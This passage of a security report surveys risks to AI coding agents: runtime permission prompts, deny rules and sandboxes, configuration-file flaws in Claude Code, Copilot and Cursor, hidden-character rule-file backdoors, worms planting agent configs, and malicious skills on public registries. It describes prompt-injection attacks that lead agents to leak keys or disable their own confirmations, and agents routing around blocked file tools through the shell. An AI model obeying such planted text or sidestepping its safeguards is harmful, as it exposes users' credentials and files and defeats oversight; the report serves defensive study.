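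Many owners do not maintain these files well. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined the files of 100 popular open-source projects and found at least one of six common mistakes in 91. After manual review, they counted 58 files that repeated style rules normally enforced by automatic tools, 16 that contained conflicting instructions, and 24 that had never changed since their creation, although work on those projects had continued. Mistakes often occurred together in the same file, such as excessive length and repeated style rules. Forty-two files were longer than the 200 lines that Anthropic recommends as a maximum, though McMillan's experiment provides no support for that limit.

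None of the six mistakes is a security flaw, and the researchers left out exposed keys because that problem is not specific to agents. The most common mistake they found is that owners often write out formatting rules that a program could check, whereas Yan found that most of the security rules owners write have no ready-made control.

### Controls outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, much as an operating system confines a program whether or not the program is trustworthy. In terms of the consent gap, such controls shrink A or require approval for parts of it.

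Enforced limits on agents matter even without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow a user's instruction, in some cases because the runtime had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session. Prompt injection played a part in only 21. The reports show how controls fail, but not how often, because people don't post about uneventful sessions.

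In their September 2026 paper, Zhong and colleagues also compared the default protections of six runtimes. File tools are the runtime's own functions for reading and editing files. Shell commands are instructions to the operating system and can start any program.

| Runtime | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Ready-made rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
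|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Blocks | 75 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Blocks | 122 | Off until the user turns it on |

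"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the runtime offers to run it again outside.

#### Permission prompts

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user approves an action. It works well for rare actions whose effect is clear from the request, such as deleting a named folder. Most of the six runtimes prompt for at least some actions by default, though what triggers a prompt varies widely.

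An approval prompt for a shell command shows the command but not what it will do. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that script. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. Cherny's test showed the same problem, because nothing in the approved script showed what the program it downloaded would do.

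The runtime can also exempt the wrong commands from approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a common tool for testing a connection. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. Hidden text in a code file led the agent to read a secret key and run `ping` on an address that contained it. Looking up that address sent the key to the attacker.

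#### Deny rules

A deny rule can apply to a tool, a command or a path. It suits a clear and permanent ban, such as when nobody should ever run a publishing command from a certain project. Most runtimes ship with rules for shell commands, some of which allow a command or require a prompt instead of blocking it. Owners have to add rules specific to their own projects.

A rule that blocks one tool or command can fail because another can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a policy on the runtime's own file tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent that could not open a file with those tools could still print it from the shell. In 52 reports, a filter on shell commands failed because it checked the command's text rather than its effect. For example, blocking the usual deletion command does not stop a Python program from deleting the same file. An agent can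 get around a rule this way without bad intentions, because it normally tries another method after an error.

#### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox, unlike a deny rule on a command, applies no matter which command the agent uses. A file sandbox can keep a script out of the user's personal folders, and a network sandbox can limit its connections to approved addresses. A strict address list would probably have stopped the download in Cherny's test, just as the web version of Claude blocked the upload in the earlier PowerPoint experiment. If the download had succeeded, a file sandbox would have limited the encryption to folders the skill could write to.

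A sandbox leaves everything inside it exposed. In 42% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew the extent of the harm, it reached beyond the project folder. A sandbox limited to the project might have prevented many of those cases, but it would have done little for the other 58%, because an agent normally needs to write to the project it is working on.

Yan notes that in Claude Code a list of allowed addresses blocks nothing unless the owner also turns on a strict mode or the organisation locks the list through its managed policy. An owner who adds only the list may wrongly believe that all other addresses are blocked.

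Sandbox defaults vary more than those of any other control. Codex and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leave the decision to the user; and OpenCode has no sandbox. Red Hat states that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, which is true by default but not when the user has turned on isolation for shell commands.

#### Credentials out of reach

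Users cannot undo the theft of a password the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup. The safest arrangement is to give an agent access only to the passwords and keys its task requires, because even a fully deceived agent cannot leak a key it cannot read.

According to Yan, Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting keeps named credential files and environment variables away from shell commands in the sandbox. The setting works only after the user has turned on the sandbox and named the credentials, and Claude Code's own file tools need separate deny rules. With any runtime, a user can get a similar result by following Cherny's advice to use a virtual machine with limited access, and by keeping personal credentials off it.

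Some tasks still require credentials. An agent needs access to publish a package or update a cloud service, and a harmful skill can misuse that access without copying the key.

### What the controls cost

Prompts lose their value when there are too many of them. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had given automatic approval, and some had switched on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Zhong and colleagues call this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code's setup check offers to make auto mode, which removes prompts, the user's default. A user who accepts relies more on the other controls.

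The problem with sandboxes is that they block useful work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, including some that stopped test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Repeated offers to rerun a failed command without the sandbox can lead users to turn it off altogether. One Cursor user disabled a different safeguard, delete protection, so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

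Some skills need wide access to be useful. Li and colleagues give the example of document skills that read and write files anywhere in a project and would break under a tight file sandbox. They suggest matching the strictness of the sandbox to each skill's declared needs, but the declaration this depends on is missing. A runtime cannot distinguish a skill that needs access to the whole project from one that requests it unnecessarily.

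Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a research file system for Linux designed so that not everything has to be decided in advance. It sits between the agent and the user's real files, and keeps the agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts or rejects them at the end. It also records the state of the files after each command, so the agent can inspect what a command changed and undo it. When a program tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS prompts the user about that file rather than the command.

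In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as with the ordinary set-up, and the user was interrupted less often.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and the design covers only files. It could have kept Cherny's ransomware from reaching the original documents until the user accepted the changes. It would not control where an agent sends a file the user has allowed it to read, so it would still need a network sandbox.

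## Project configuration files that run commands or change later sessions

Some of an agent's settings files come with the repository it is working in. These files can make the runtime execute a command at startup, start an MCP server, skip a permission prompt or send its traffic to a different address. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, observe that developers think of such files as metadata and rarely review them as closely as application code.

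Starting an agent in a project folder is enough to make the runtime act on the project's settings file. A build script can do as much damage, but a developer has to run it. The model makes no decision when the runtime acts on the settings file, so training the model to refuse harmful instructions doesn't help.

### Three flaws in Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, reported three such flaws to Anthropic in 2025 and described them publicly on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three.

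The first flaw concerned hooks. The researchers added a hook to a project's settings that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code asked its usual question about trusting the folder and mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened at once. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command, so a user could reasonably have expected another question. The fault lay in what the prompt had led people to expect, since the command ran after consent. Anthropic rewrote the warning. The advisory text in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) acknowledges that the old warning did not make clear that accepting would allow execution without further confirmation.

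The clearer warning made it harder to trick a user into accepting, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way around it. Claude Code had two settings that let a project approve its own MCP servers in advance, so that a whole team would get the same tools without set-up. When the repository's settings file contained these, Claude Code ran the server's start command immediately. The calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before anyone could have read the prompt, so refusing would have been too late. Anthropic now makes the servers wait for the user's approval.

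The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret Anthropic uses to identify and bill an account. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so an attacker who chose the address would receive the key. When the researchers directed the requests to their own machine, Claude Code sent several, each containing the full key, before they had answered the trust prompt.

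Someone who stole one developer's key could run up charges and also expose a whole team's files, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share files. Anthropic blocked downloads of files that users had uploaded, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy. Anthropic's fix holds back all such requests until the user accepts the prompt.

Secondary accounts sometimes mix up the identifiers, so the table follows Check Point's own page. That page lists no CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for the hooks flaw.

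| Flaw | What happened, and when | Identifier | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | A command ran after the user accepted a vague prompt | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 36 |
| MCP servers | A command ran before the user could read the prompt | CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 |
| API address | The key left the machine before the user answered the prompt | CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 61 |

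### Why the same flaw kept coming back

Other researchers found more ways to run code before the prompt. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, noticed that Claude Code ran Git, the version control program, to check the state of the project before prompting the user. A project's Git settings can name a program for Git to run during that check. Anthropic removed the check from startup, but a later version still ran five other Git commands at that stage, and Nizry found a way to start a program through one of them. Two kinds of entry in Claude Code's own project settings, one of them a hook, could also run commands before the prompt. Anthropic had fixed all of these flaws by 16 December 2025.

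GitLab's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025) described a similar case with Yarn, a package manager. Just checking Yarn's version number could run code named in the project's Yarn settings. In March 2026, OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) described a more direct route. A project's settings could put Claude Code into a mode without permission prompts, which also kept the trust prompt from appearing.

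The rule that nothing from the project runs before the user agrees is hard to keep, because it covers every helper program that the runtime starts, and each of those may read its own settings. Patching only the reported route leaves the others open. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky similarly complains that Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for settings that a repository should not control, and that each patch dealt only with the reported setting.

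### Agents that rewrite their own settings

An attacker can also get the agent to write the harmful setting. The repository may then contain nothing suspicious when the user clones it.

GitHub Copilot could create and change files in a project without approval, and the changes took effect immediately. It could even write a project setting that turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* showed that text planted in a source file could lead the agent to add this setting and then run commands on the machine. Web pages and tool results could carry the same text.

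The author reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in its August security update. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-53773, is dated 12 August, 44 days after the report. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, although the demonstration used Visual Studio Code, a separate editor.

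Cursor, an AI code editor, asked the user before its agent edited an existing settings file whose name began with a dot, but not before the agent created one. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-54135, an injected instruction could therefore make the agent create an MCP settings file in any project that lacked one, and Cursor would run the command in it.

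Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, gave a slightly different account. SC Media quotes the company as finding that the agent's edit was saved to disk and triggered the command even if the user rejected the edit. Aim Security reported the flaw on 7 July 2025 and said version 1.3 fixed it, whereas the official record lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version.

In both products, the permission prompts worked as designed until the agent changed the file that controlled them. An approval step gives little protection if the program it restrains can edit the settings for that step.

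### Hidden characters in rule files

Prose configuration files can hide an attack from even a careful reviewer. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters, such as those that control how letters join or which way a line of text runs. Many editors and web pages don't show them, but a model receives them along with the rest of the text. An attacker can therefore use them to write instructions to the model that a reviewer can't see.

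Karliner (2025), of Pillar Security, called this attack the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*. Karliner prepared a rule file for Cursor that appeared to contain ordinary advice on web pages, then asked the agent for a simple page. The agent produced a page that loaded a script from an outside site, and its reply did not mention the script. Karliner also demonstrated the attack with Copilot. The attack can harm people who visit the finished page, even if they have never used an agent, and anyone who copies the project also gets the rule file.

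Cursor heard about the problem on 26 February 2025 and replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. It kept that position on 8 March, after a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May its website began to warn users when a file contains hidden text. GitHub's argument is partly convincing, since the added script was visible in the generated page. Cursor's is weaker, because users can hardly take responsibility for text that the reviewing tool doesn't display.

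Karliner gave no success rates. Embrace The Red also tried invisible instructions on Copilot and found them unreliable because models often refused them and Visual Studio Code usually marked the characters. A program can easily detect hidden characters, and a warning like GitHub's removes most of the risk from them. The warning doesn't address harmful rules in plain English, which agents often follow, as the experiments with skills showed.

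### Effects that outlast the skill

A harmful skill can affect later sessions even after the user deletes it. Suppose a skill for writing reports contains an instruction to add a line to the project's CLAUDE.md, and that line tells the agent to send a copy of each report to an outside address. If the user later deletes the skill, the line stays in the file, and Claude Code loads it at the start of every session as one of the project's own instructions. If somebody commits the file, colleagues who never installed the skill also receive the instruction. An instruction injected through a web page can also cause an agent to add such a line, and the line can be in AGENTS.md or in the notes that some agents keep between sessions.

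Li and colleagues make this kind of persistence one of their seven threat categories. *Ring-0 by Default*, by a different group (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares agents with operating systems and describes an agent's memory as a store without integrity protection, so the agent cannot detect tampering. The group also altered saved conversations, and Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when the session resumed. These experiments tested whether a barrier existed and do not show how often an attack would succeed.

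Criminals were using configuration files in this way by mid-2026. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that starts from a poisoned software package or an infected repository. It steals the developer's GitHub token, lists every repository the token can change, and commits configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Visual Studio Code to them. When a colleague opens one of those repositories, the worm runs again with the colleague's access. Removing the original package from its registry does not stop the worm. Fogel, drawing partly on other investigators' work, reports that it reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories.

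Fogel writes that some of these hooks run with no prompt. A patched version of Claude Code should still show the folder trust prompt first, so the description probably fits best when a developer has already trusted the folder, as is usual with a colleague's repository.

A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, looks for agent settings in the user's home directory, where they apply to more than one project. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) found that it adds its hook alongside the developer's existing ones, which keep working. For agents that read prose rules, it writes an instruction to run the worm's program without mentioning it. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* compares this with older malware that added itself to the operating system's scheduled jobs. According to WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026), another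 wave in August 2026 committed its files to every branch it could reach, so a team that cleaned only the main branch would still have had infected files on other branches.

### Text editors had the same problem

The text editor Vim has long supported modelines, which are lines near the top or bottom of a file that set editor options such as the width of a tab. Modelines were meant for formatting, but some options could run commands, so a file could run commands as soon as someone opened it in Vim (CVE-2002-1377). Vim's developers restricted what modelines could do, but in 2019 a researcher found a way around the restrictions (CVE-2019-12735).

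The editor Visual Studio Code can run programs from a project's files, for example to build the software or check its style. Dias (2021) explains in *Workspace Trust* that Microsoft first added a separate warning for each dangerous feature. Users then faced many slightly different prompts, and the developers had to add another whenever somebody found another way for a project to run code. In 2021 Microsoft replaced these with one prompt asking whether to trust the whole folder. If the user declines, the editor switches to Restricted Mode, which displays the code but disables features that might run it.

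The team had first tried a less intrusive design, in which the editor opened every new folder in Restricted Mode and showed a small notification. Few people noticed the notification, and in user studies they assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. The team therefore chose a large prompt that appears as soon as a folder opens.

Nizry points out that Visual Studio Code once ran the Git status check before its trust prompt (CVE-2021-43891), as did the JetBrains editors (CVE-2022-24346). Anthropic could have known about the flaw from these published cases years before Nizry found it in Claude Code.

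Dias wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet exploited such a route through Visual Studio Code, but by January 2026 attackers were doing so. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a campaign attributed to North Korea, in which victims often believed the repository was part of a job application. Microsoft (2026) found repositories of the same kind, with a task file that ran as soon as a developer opened and trusted the folder.

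### Whether one prompt for a folder is enough

Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that Daniel Imms, of the Visual Studio Code team, defended the single prompt after Xhaflaire's findings appeared. Imms argued that the prompt states the risk plainly and that users who accept it for a stranger's code have bypassed the protection themselves. The editor cannot list what will run, because that depends on the user's extensions. Critics replied that people click through the warning without understanding it, and one long-time user admitted not knowing what Restricted Mode was. Imms said that the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks, but that a trusted folder could still run code in other ways.

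Anthropic takes a similar view of Claude Code. When Utevsky reported that a trusted repository could start MCP servers of its choice, Anthropic replied that accepting the trust prompt is consent to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may treat acceptance this way but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. An older version of the prompt warned about MCP servers and included an option to trust the folder without them. Since version 2.1, the prompt has asked only whether the user created or trusts the project. It mentions that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can read the user's files anywhere on the machine.

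Of the four command-line agents Utevsky tested, Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI gave a general warning about MCP, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI did not mention MCP. In all four, the default answer was to trust the folder, so pressing Enter was enough to start the servers.

A single trust prompt is a reasonable defence against an unfamiliar repository, provided that nothing runs before the user answers. Unlike the older separate warnings, it also covers attack routes that nobody has discovered yet. It is inadequate as the only defence because the user decides at one moment whether to trust the people behind a project, and a dangerous file may arrive later. A developer can be right to trust a colleague's repository and still be exposed when a worm uses the colleague's stolen token to commit a file. Visual Studio Code also lets users trust a parent folder and everything below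 it, and Techzine notes that new subfolders can then become trusted automatically.

Build servers compile and test code without anyone present, so there is no prompt to answer. Utevsky showed that when Anthropic's official GitHub Action for Claude Code ran on a stranger's proposed change, it could start the stranger's MCP server and expose the build server's passwords and keys.

Asking about everything separately would bring back the problem that Microsoft had before 2021. A second prompt only for settings that start programs or remove other prompts would interrupt people much less often. It could show the command, preselect refusal, and appear again if the command changed. Claude Code already shows a similar prompt, with "No, exit" preselected, when project settings switch off permission checks. Utevsky asks for the same treatment of MCP servers, and the case is strong because a server starts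 without any decision by the model.

### Protecting the files

Some settings have no good reason to come from a repository. Utevsky recommends that runtimes accept automatic approval of MCP servers only from the user's own settings, an organisation's policy or the command line. Individuals and companies using Claude Code can already enforce this with a managed settings file, which overrides project settings. Fogel notes that administrators can also restrict Claude Code to hooks they have approved.

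Agents should not be able to change these files unasked. The operating system or a sandbox has to enforce this restriction, since Li, Huang and colleagues confirmed that an agent can get around a block in its file tool by using the shell. The restriction is straightforward for settings but awkward for CLAUDE.md and memory notes, which many users want the agent to update. For those, the runtime can show the user each proposed change and write it only after approval.

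Teams can review changes to all these files as they review code, using a tool that displays hidden characters. Tenable recommends requiring a second person's approval and recording a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. An automated check can then stop a build if a file no longer matches its hash. A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe, and an attacker who can commit to the repository may be able to replace a hash stored there. On build servers, it is safest not to run agents on changes proposed by strangers, and to keep valuable credentials off any machine where agents do run on such changes.

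After an attack, someone has to delete the skill or package and also check the prose files, the memory notes, the settings in the home directory and every branch of the affected repositories. The worm that Fogel studied installs a background program that deletes the user's files if the stolen token stops working, so the user should disconnect the machine and remove that program before revoking the token.

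## Public registries: impersonation, campaigns and how many skills are malicious

A worm can put a harmful configuration file into a project that a developer already trusts, but a person or an agent usually has to choose a harmful skill. Both find skills largely through public registries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 86,800 on skills.sh and 36,109 on SkillsDirectory as of 9 March 2026. ClawHub stores the skills itself. The other two mainly link to GitHub repositories, and their command-line tools download skills from there.

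All three registries required little of publishers. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by a Chinese security company, notes that in early February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. SkillsDirectory also relies on a GitHub login. Publishers don't log in to skills.sh. It lists a skill when somebody installs it from GitHub using the skills.sh tool with usage reporting on, so an attacker can get a skill listed by installing it once.

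### Look-alike names and borrowed popularity

Attackers have long registered misspelt names of popular packages on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code. They do the same with skills. In one campaign on ClawHub, 29 skills had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch anyone who mistyped the name of the registry's own tool.

Other attackers copy a whole project or a developer's identity. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. The repositories delivered a program that steals passwords and active login sessions. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that one account copied a known developer's profile and used a name that differed from the developer's by one character.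 The repositories appeared in more than 600 listings on public AI registries. Some registries reproduced the attacker's front page, including the download link, on their own sites.

Island also tested whether agents would find these repositories by themselves. When asked for a free MCP server for Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository first. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious one's installation steps, which included dismissing a Windows security warning. On other attempts, Claude Code examined the malicious repository more closely and advised against it. These are single examples and give no error rate, but they show that a user who leaves the search to an agent can still end up with an impostor.

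People often judge an unfamiliar skill by its install count and its GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. Stars belong to a repository, not to the individual skills in it, so a new skill gets the stars of any repository that accepts it. The security firm AIR demonstrated this with a test skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR proposed adding the skill to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days.

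AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The skill only collected email addresses. The count is AIR's own, and the company had an interest in a large number because it was launching a marketplace for managed skills. The demonstration of borrowed stars doesn't depend on that number.

Install and download counters are no safer. They count every install or download, so one person or automated build can raise a skill's total, and its rank in ClawHub's search results, by installing it repeatedly.

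### Abandoned repositories

An attacker can also take over the address of a skill that people already use. When GitHub users rename their accounts, their old usernames become available to others. GitHub redirects old links until someone claims the old username and creates a repository with the same name as the original. A registry that still lists the old address will then deliver the new owner's files under the original skill's name. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that had reached a certain number of downloads.

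To find skills exposed in this way, Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned account names and checked, without creating any repositories, whether GitHub would let them reuse the old repository names. Seven repositories were open to takeover. These held 121 skills, 77 listed on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. Because each account had to be registered by hand, they tested only repositories with at least five stars, so the true totals are probably higher.

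The 121 skills could have been used in an attack, but there is no sign that anyone had done so. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could use them. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies, but this does not protect against a publisher who uploads a harmful skill.

### ClawHavoc

ClawHub opened in January 2026, and the first large campaign against it began the same month. Koi, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on the registry and found that 341 of them, or 11.9%, were malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with an OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

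The skills were advertised as tools for tasks such as cryptocurrency tracking, YouTube summaries and automatic updates. Their documentation looked professional, and Antiy CERT found that it was often 500 to 700 lines long. A prerequisites section listed a helper program as required. The Windows instructions linked to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. The Mac instructions gave a command to paste into the Terminal. That command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and the keys people use to log in to other machines.

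The instructions in this attack were written mainly for a person, who would run the command and infect the machine without the agent's involvement, so the attack did not need to trick the language model. A fake prerequisite looks normal because, as the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2026) points out, many honest skills also ask users to download a program or paste a command during set-up.

The six malicious skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two were working prediction-market tools with a command hidden in their search code, so using them as intended gave the attacker control of the machine. Three offered a fake authentication program. The last claimed to report the weather but sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its access keys.

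Antiy CERT reconstructed the timing from ClawHub's records. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, and only a few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. OpenSourceMalware independently counted 354 skills from that account. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, and an advisory on 3 February said the known skills had been removed by hand.

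By 5 February, Antiy CERT had found at least 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts in ClawHub's historical records. Two accounts had published 1,067 of them, or 90%. Koi's count, updated on 16 February, was lower, at 824, although the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then. Koi does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Antiy CERT included packages that ClawHub had already removed, while Koi repeatedly scanned the skills available at the time.

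The clean-up was still incomplete on 5 February, when 60 packages from one of the twelve accounts remained available. They had 14,285 downloads between them, though that figure doesn't show how many people followed the fake instructions and were infected. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient. An attacker with three accounts could presumably also use the button to hide a legitimate skill.

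The registry's growth was part of the difficulty. Snyk, another security company, saw daily submissions of skills rise from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. The campaign itself accounts for some of the rise, with 386 malicious uploads on one day. By April, ClawHub held nearly 50,000 skills, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

### The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh

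The second large campaign was slower and aimed at agents more directly. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to the GitHub account karli-paperclip, whose first visible activity was on 2 July 2026. That day the attacker created an organisation named getpaperclipai, imitating paperclipai, the maker of the popular AI tool Paperclip. The attacker copied Paperclip's entire source code and the useful skills that came with it into the new organisation.

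The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July, when they were still harmless. The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program on 6 July and to the skills' own documents on 11 July. The skills had therefore begun to gain installs and a reputation before they became dangerous. On 11 July they ranked eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a person who read only those would have seen nothing wrong. The harmful command was in a second document, which the agent was to open only when Paperclip needed installing. Several skills sent the agent to that document through another skill. The document presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and told the agent to download and run a program before installing that copy.

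The downloaded program searched for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on Windows. Its targets included keys for cloud services, package registries and databases, as well as the settings of coding agents. It sent what it found to the attacker.

The same attacker published two Python packages containing a similar program on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The poisoned skills stayed up for about three weeks. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Detection was much faster on PyPI, the older registry, though the comparison isn't entirely fair to skills.sh because the packages contained the malicious code, while the skill documents only told an agent where to get it.

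Zenity put the total at more than 1.7 million installs across a family of skills that shared a repository and referred to one another. Someone who installed the whole family could be counted several times, and the total includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Zenity says it does not know the number of victims.

Some of the installs may have been the attacker's own. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after an unknown account had created the repository. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 755 of 62,219 skills on skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs. Such a quick start is suspicious for an unadvertised copy, although the registry may have been much busier by July and Zenity doesn't accuse the attacker of inflating the count.

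### Why the estimates differ so widely

Campaigns like these show that malicious skills exist and reach popular lists, but it is harder to say how common they are. Holzbauer and colleagues report that the automated scanners ClawHub relies on had flagged 46.8% of its skills by March 2026, while a study of two other registries confirmed fewer than one skill in 600 as malicious. The figures differ mostly because the first counts skills that scanners flagged and the second counts skills confirmed as malicious.

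One often-cited figure, 26.1%, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 42,447 skills from the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025. They then removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. The 26.1% is 8,126 skills out of this smaller set.

The researchers searched the skills for 14 risky patterns using fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers, and a language model then judged each skill that either method had picked out. In a test on 200 skills that two experts had labelled by hand, the experts had labelled 86.7% of the skills the system flagged as vulnerable, and the system found 82.5% of all the skills they had labelled that way. The researchers estimated the true share of vulnerable skills at between 23% and 30%, because the language model's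 verdicts varied somewhat from run to run.

They use "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate malice, careless programming and anything else that could enable harm. A script that installs other software without specifying an exact version counts, as does a skill that asks for more access than it needs. Legitimate security testing tools also score badly because they do dangerous things on purpose, so the 26.1% is an estimate of how many skills deserve a closer look. A smaller group, 5.2%, had a pattern that the researchers rated as high severity and thought strongly suggested malice, but they had not run the skills to check.

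Snyk's audit of February 2026 covered 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. It found at least one critical issue, such as malware or prompt injection, in 534 of them (13.4%) and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. A critical issue is more serious than a risky pattern, but it is still a judgement about what a skill could do. The title of Snyk's article refers to 1,467 malicious payloads, which could be confusing because that number is 36.8% of the skills examined. Holzbauer and colleagues cite that same share for lesser weaknesses, such as access keys left in the text.

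Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, set out to count confirmed malice. The team shares four members with the previous study and used the same two registries, a month later. It started with 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Fixed rules and a language model searched every skill for 14 patterns known from earlier attacks. They picked out 4,287 candidates.
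2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake keys, and recorded its network connections and file access. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the machine or a connection to an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers separately reviewed all 762, comparing what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

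Most of the other 605 were harmless tools that need sensitive access, such as password managers and security-testing programs. The registries removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills after reviewing the researchers' reports.

| Source | Skills examined | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132, December 2025 | 26.1% | At least one risky pattern, deliberate or careless |
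| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | The same | 5.2% | At least one high-severity pattern |
| Snyk | 3,984, early 2026 | 13.4% | At least one critical issue |
| Snyk | The same | 1.9% | Confirmed malicious |
| Koi | 2,857, about 1 February 2026 | 11.9% | Malicious, nearly all from one campaign |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | 4.4% | A pattern known from earlier attacks |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same | 0.77% | Suspicious behaviour when run |
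| Liu, Chen and colleagues | The same | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious |

The fall from 26.1% to 0.16% comes mainly from different definitions and standards of proof, since both figures come from the same registries within about a month. The second study also dropped some of the broadest patterns, such as software without a fixed version, which helps explain why only 4.4% of its skills passed the first step.

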